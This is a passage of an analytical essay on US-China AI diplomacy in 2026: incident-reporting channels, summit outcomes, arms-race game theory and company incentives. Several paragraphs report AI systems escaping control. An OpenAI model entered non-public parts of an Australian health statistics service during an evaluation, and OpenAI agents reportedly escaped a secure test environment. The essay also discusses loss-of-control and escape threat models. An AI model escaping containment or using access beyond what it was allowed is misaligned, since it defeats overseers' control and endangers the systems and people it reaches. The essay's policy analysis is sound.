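Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody outside the two governments knows what kind of notice each side would have to give. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". A news report on the summit, reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), said the visit was marked "more by pomp than substance". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough but thought the new working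 groups might keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Michael Kratsios immediately wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it drift toward global governance, which he had rejected in India in February (Stan quotes the post). In Beijing, a spokesperson said that China was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

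The fullest account of what China wanted from the next round came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), it cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to move on to specific problems in November. The post sets out three possible lines of work:

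- Agree on a scale of risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control.
- Settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't.
- Place the subject in a wider framework, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The post's example of an incident that both governments would need to hear about immediately is a model that runs out of control or escapes. The argument about the race concerns this kind of loss, and a reporting rule would apply to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Penalties for failing to report would be a real burden on both. But the source is an unnamed person speaking through a semi-official account, and the third proposal is close to what Kratsios had just ruled out.

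### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November, a week before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, but warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. Testing before release would matter more than the hotline if it led to common standards, because a government could then learn something about its rival's models before an accident. China's public summary of the agenda didn't mention testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

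Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). They had taken almost the same positions in Washington eight weeks earlier.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This understanding is much broader than the Lima commitment, because it would cover missiles, drones and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons, but it is also much looser. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions" in the same sentence,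 and a swarm of small drones that picks its own targets would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Lima commitment appeared in both governments' accounts, whereas this one rests on Bessent's interview. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips and cut off some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans involved in military operations, and he was right, since the two countries can agree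 to keep people in charge of weapons while racing to build better AI.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. A week later, after the leaders had gone home, Abiri (2026) still described it as planned for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), an article for the Chinese news site Caixin. Bessent's public account of Shenzhen covers what the presidents agreed but does not mention a meeting of the dialogue. Officials may have met there quietly, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The governments do not appear to have published a list of participants or an agenda, so there is no public evidence that anyone discussed the risk of AI escaping human control.

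### What the agreements amount to

| Step | Danger described | A country's own AI as a source? | Authority | What either side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misaligned models, misuse | Implied | Ministers | Nothing |
| Geneva, 2024 | Mainly misuse | Not stated | Diplomats and security officials | Nothing |
| Lima, 2024 | Machines deciding to use nuclear weapons | Implied | Both presidents | An option neither was known to want |
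| Beijing, May 2026 | None | Not stated | Both presidents | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Incidents", undefined | Implied | Both presidents | Nothing so far |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI acting alone in major military operations | Implied | Both presidents, by the American account | Nothing known |

A sceptic can explain the whole record without assuming that either government fears superintelligence. Each could have agreed to every line in the table while planning to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Both want to look like responsible powers. China gains standing with other countries when Xi calls for human control and Trump objects to rules, and Trump gains something to tell the company heads and legislators who have been asking him to act. Beijing may also still value the dialogue mostly because it supports the wider relationship, as Geopolitechs thought it did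 in 2024.

The case for small steps rests on how little the two governments trust each other. Robert Jervis recommended dividing large bargains into small exchanges when trust is low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, would begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Agreeing on definitions would also help, because a government cannot promise to report a serious loss of control, or to slow down after one, until it and its partner agree on what the phrase means.

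In the model used earlier, a government that put the harm from losing control at 2 had to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. By a rough calculation, if it starts at 50 per cent, it needs evidence that is nearly four times as likely to come from a rival that would hold back as from one that would race. If a restrained rival would always sign a declaration and a racing rival would sign nine times out of ten, a signature raises confidence only to about 53 per cent. Thirteen signatures would be enough, provided that each was a fresh decision. But if a racing rival would sign every time, no number of signatures would help. A single act that a racing rival would perform only one time in four would raise confidence more than a dozen declarations would.

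By this standard the incident channel is the most promising item on the list, although neither government has given anything up for it yet. Bessent described it as a way for either government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. A government that used it would admit that its companies had lost control of something and would give its rival useful intelligence, so a government bent on winning the race would have good reason to keep quiet. After a warning, both governments would know about the incident and each would know that the other knew, which no speech by Xi or Trump has achieved.

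No public rules yet require anyone to call. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The September texts don't make clear whether Washington would have to report a similar incident to Beijing. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fears that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack, EconoTimes reports. Abiri points out that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. He would like the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

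The Cold War is both an encouraging precedent and a warning. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and within two months agreed to ban most nuclear tests. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war, which is much more specific than "incidents". Crisis communication made an accidental war less likely, but both countries went on building missiles through the 1970s.

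China and the United States have a discouraging history of communicating in a crisis. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

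## Why leaders who fear losing control may still race

After the September summit, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. She said this "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Fear of losing control can restrain a race only if leaders in both countries think their own engineers could lose control of an AI, expect whoever builds it to suffer too, know that the other side agrees, and fear that outcome more than they want to win. Critics have found weak points in most of these requirements, and in the assumption that governments decide how fast AI develops.

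### When defeat looks as bad as disaster

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI to avoid falling behind an adversary. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. If several powers accepted such a risk, they would be playing "global Russian roulette". Two months earlier, Alexandr Wang had himself run an advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

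Officials who think like this already believe that their own engineers could lose control of AI and that their country would suffer. But they consider losing the race just as bad, so their fear does not outweigh the prize. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, they would have a C of about zero and would race.

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for a situation in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The term comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the finance scholar David Tan models a country's decision whether to launch its AI system. If the country waits, either its rival's system works and the country loses its independence, or that system escapes and ruins everyone.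 Waiting prevents neither outcome, so the country launches even when it expects to lose by doing so. In Tan's model, this happens in a wider range of situations as the catastrophe gets worse.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will launch whatever happens. Tan defends the assumption by pointing out that his model starts with the race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it begins. An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose that any superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of escaping, and that a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a world without superintelligence 0.5. If the rival is certain to launch, a country does better by launching first, however terrible an escape would be. If there is an even chance that the rival will hold back for as long as the country does, waiting is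 better once an escape is more than three times as bad as a safe victory is good. If that chance is only one in ten, an escape has to be about 22 times as bad. Fear can therefore still restrain a country in the suicide region, but only if the country has some trust that its rival will hold back too.

Leaders might also be wrong about what defeat would mean. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would let one country dominate another. If AI improves through many levels of ability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Leaders who accepted this would see second place as recoverable. Tan's remedy would also make losing less damaging. He calculates that the suicide region disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize, although it is hard to see who would make a dominant country share it.

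Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the race impossible to win. Each power would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. Neither government would have to trust that fear of AI would hold the other back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would work for long, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They also worry that a government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project and start a nuclear war by attacking it.

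Showing that leaders think defeat is as bad as disaster would require an official who put the chance of losing control at, say, 10 per cent and went ahead anyway. Trump is not an example, because he denies the danger. Vice President Vance came closer when he doubted that the United States could pause a dangerous AI while China kept going.

One historical case points the other way. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, set the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as large, and the United States was then at war with Germany and feared that Germany might build a bomb first. However, calculations put the danger below Compton's limit, so he never had to choose between a risk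 above it and defeat.

### The case for keeping a lead

A leader who fears uncontrollable AI may still want their own country to develop advanced AI first because they think it would be more careful than its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects "extreme safety risks" once AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, and thinks the United States may have to stop for six months during that process or devote much of its computing power to alignment research. He argues that a two-month lead would be too short for either, but a two-year lead would be long enough to give some of it up, so racing now would allow the country to slow down when caution matters most.

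Aschenbrenner also thinks that shared fear cannot produce a treaty. He argues that evidence that made both governments fear superintelligence would also make them want it more, because they would see that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he says, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a country that broke an AI treaty might win the race with a short secret programme. He would therefore negotiate only after it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology because it had no better option.

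In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues replied that this plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime once it had won, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that although Aschenbrenner fears superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

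The point about the administration is a little harsh, because the accord Trump signed in September calls on companies to check whether their models are aligned. But it doesn't call on them to use up any of their lead, which Aschenbrenner's plan would require.

The plan also depends on how large the lead is. If it is only two or three months, as the Asia Society estimates, it leaves little or no margin for safety by Aschenbrenner's own reckoning. Supporters of a lead can answer that computing power matters more than the current gap between models. Anthropic, in a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid giving it up. That lead could widen the gap between models again, but until it does, the United States has little time to set aside for safety.

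Even if one country really is more careful than the other, it could share a method of alignment instead of racing. It would have reason to do so, because no state gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But unlike these devices, which don't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI follow orders reliably could also make it a better weapon.

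Shared fear can check a race only if leaders doubt their own engineers as well as the other side's, and leaders who race on these grounds do not doubt their own. One sign of this would be officials calling a Chinese model dangerous but not an American model with the same test results. One test of a government that says it wants a lead for safety is whether it ever gives up any of that lead to make AI safer. Amodei has offered to use up the American lead in this way, but the administration has not.

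### Why each step looks safe

A leader can believe that superintelligence might escape and still see no reason to stop work on the next model, because AI brings large rewards long before that point. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI on 4 June. That month it also reportedly had half a dozen engineers working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. China has civilian rewards to pursue. Asia Times (2026) reports that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that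 every percentage point of improvement in factory yield turns directly into profit.

Nobody knows at which step the danger begins. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that the moment AI becomes a decisive capability "will likely be recognised only in hindsight". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* considers whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

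Anthropic's own coding shows how easily a threshold can become unclear. In early 2025 its AI model, Claude, wrote less than a tenth of the code added to the company's internal projects. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. Anthropic presented this as a step towards AI that builds its own successors. Gary Marcus, a prominent industry critic, replied that engineers were still supervising faster programming tools, and that this was very different from AI improving itself. Both descriptions could be accurate, in which case no particular day in those sixteen months stood out as the time to stop.

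Small risks also add up. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 2 per cent chance of losing control. Many leaders might accept that for an economic or military advantage. Over ten generations the combined risk would be about 18 per cent, which some of the same leaders would have refused if offered it all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that people could give up control through a series of sensible-looking decisions.

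The next step can even look like a safety measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that alignment researchers learn more from capable systems than from weak ones, and that AI might eventually do much of the research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but it closed the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the promised fifth of the company's computing power. Some precautions also don't speed up when models improve, because legislatures still need time to debate laws and governments still need time to negotiate with each other.

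In each of these cases, the rewards come from the next model and the danger seems to come from a later one, so fear does not outweigh the prize when leaders have to decide. However, gradual progress also makes restraint less risky. If no single step lets a country dominate its rival, a country can miss one without being ruined. Governments could therefore agree in advance on a level of capability they were confident of controlling and hold there until safety research raised that level. The rising limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would work roughly this way.

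If a developer stopped when its model reached the limit, an early agreement could work. If it instead rewrote the definition, weakened the test or declared the model an exception, that would be good evidence that each step looked safe to the people taking it. A run of successes could make this more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that because nuclear deterrence has not failed so far, states have come to behave as if it will always succeed.

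### Companies with their own reasons to race

The US and Chinese governments might both become afraid enough to want to stop AI development while their companies carried on. A company that releases a better model keeps the extra revenue but shares any global catastrophe with everyone else. The most it can lose is its own value, whereas a state could lose its people. A company that slows down alone also loses customers to domestic competitors, whatever happens in China. What the two governments believe, or know about each other, would not change these incentives until they acted on it. The argument that shared fear would check a race is therefore weak where it assumes that the leaders who are afraid also set the pace of development.

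Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is consistent both with a trust dilemma and with a wish only to raise its share price. On 1 June it filed confidential papers for a share listing, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Three days later, it warned that AI systems might be designing their own successors within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. On 9 June it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University treats the warning largely as a way to attract investors. Anthropic had explained, though, that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving much for safety.

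American companies that try to slow down together face a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his call to slow down and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They argue that customers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition. Competition law generally treats an agreement among rivals to hold back a product as harmful to customers, so a safety agreement looks much like a cartel.

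The plaintiffs take the danger seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption from competition law, as Amodei had done.

The lawsuit therefore points to the best answer to the problem, which is for governments to do what companies cannot safely do alone. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the penalty for being the only one to slow down, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it can force a company to withdraw its models. Tan would also make developers legally liable for disasters, so that they bore more of the risk. Nobody could collect compensation after human extinction, so Tan relies on the threat of liability to deter companies beforehand. But that threat has little force when the damage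 could be many times what a company is worth.

Some companies do stop without a rule requiring them to. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race. However, OpenAI only paused training, and it had released another model by December.

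Records of a company's decisions would show whether commercial pressure was driving the race, especially if executives had kept a launch date against the advice of their own safety staff. A legal exemption allowing companies to coordinate a slowdown would be another test. If a company still refused to slow down after its competitors had agreed to, it could no longer blame them or the law.

### Warnings that look like tactics

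A warning about AI is less useful if the other side thinks it is a trick. Both governments could be afraid and still fail to convince each other, so neither would know the fear was shared.

Chinese commentators have voiced this suspicion. In July 2026 the Party-owned newspaper *Global Times* argued that Washington no longer expected to defeat China in one blow and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Before the September summit Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, said that the United States was using the AI talks to promote global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. He predicted that the talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses". Asia Times, which reports both comments, also quotes his complaint that the United States would not compromise on access to technology or on export controls. Neither the newspaper nor Chen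 speaks for Xi, but Chinese negotiators could easily draw the same conclusion.

Some American statements give Chinese leaders reason to distrust calls for a pause. Anthropic, which has warned about AI more loudly than any of its competitors, also campaigns to keep China behind. Its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A reader in Beijing who compared this testimony with the company's call for a pause could reasonably wonder whether the pause was also meant to keep China behind.

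Americans have made similar accusations against one another. David Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge and quotes the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." Altman, who joined the call to slow down in September, had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". The most capable Chinese companies release open models, so officials in Beijing could see an attack on China in the same restrictions that American critics consider an attack on small competitors.

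American objections to Beijing's governance proposals are usually less personal. Michael Kratsios refused to let the new dialogue drift towards global governance, which China has sought since 2023, but he did not accuse Xi of inventing a danger. Aschenbrenner doubts that countries would comply with a treaty, because he expects any signatory to be tempted to start a secret programme, even if it signed sincerely. Trump's suspicion of American companies may matter more, because he has even less reason to believe Xi than to believe American executives who say they are afraid. Fortune reports that he has claimed efforts to limit AI are part of a "conspiracy".

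Evidence that a warning is self-serving doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A government can judge whether a proposal is a tactic by asking if the other side would accept the same limits. Anthropic's June proposal does fairly well by this standard, because Anthropic asks for a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped. Its position on chips does badly, because only China would lose by it. Easing export controls would probably do more than any speech to convince people like Chen, but Washington would hesitate for the reasons given in Chhabra's testimony. Sharing safety research would be a smaller concession, and Rendall and colleagues think it would signal a wish to avoid a race.

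Outsiders could detect this kind of suspicion by watching whether a government's reaction to an idea depends on who proposes it. For example, Beijing might reject an American proposal for a safety test that its own standards committee already recommended, or Washington might oppose a Chinese proposal for controls that American companies had already accepted. Zhong Yan, writing on the website of the Party's theory journal, blamed the United States for the Hugging Face incident but, encouragingly, did not suggest that OpenAI had staged it to frighten China. An accident that has already hurt another company may be harder to dismiss as a tactic than a forecast from a company that is about to sell its shares.
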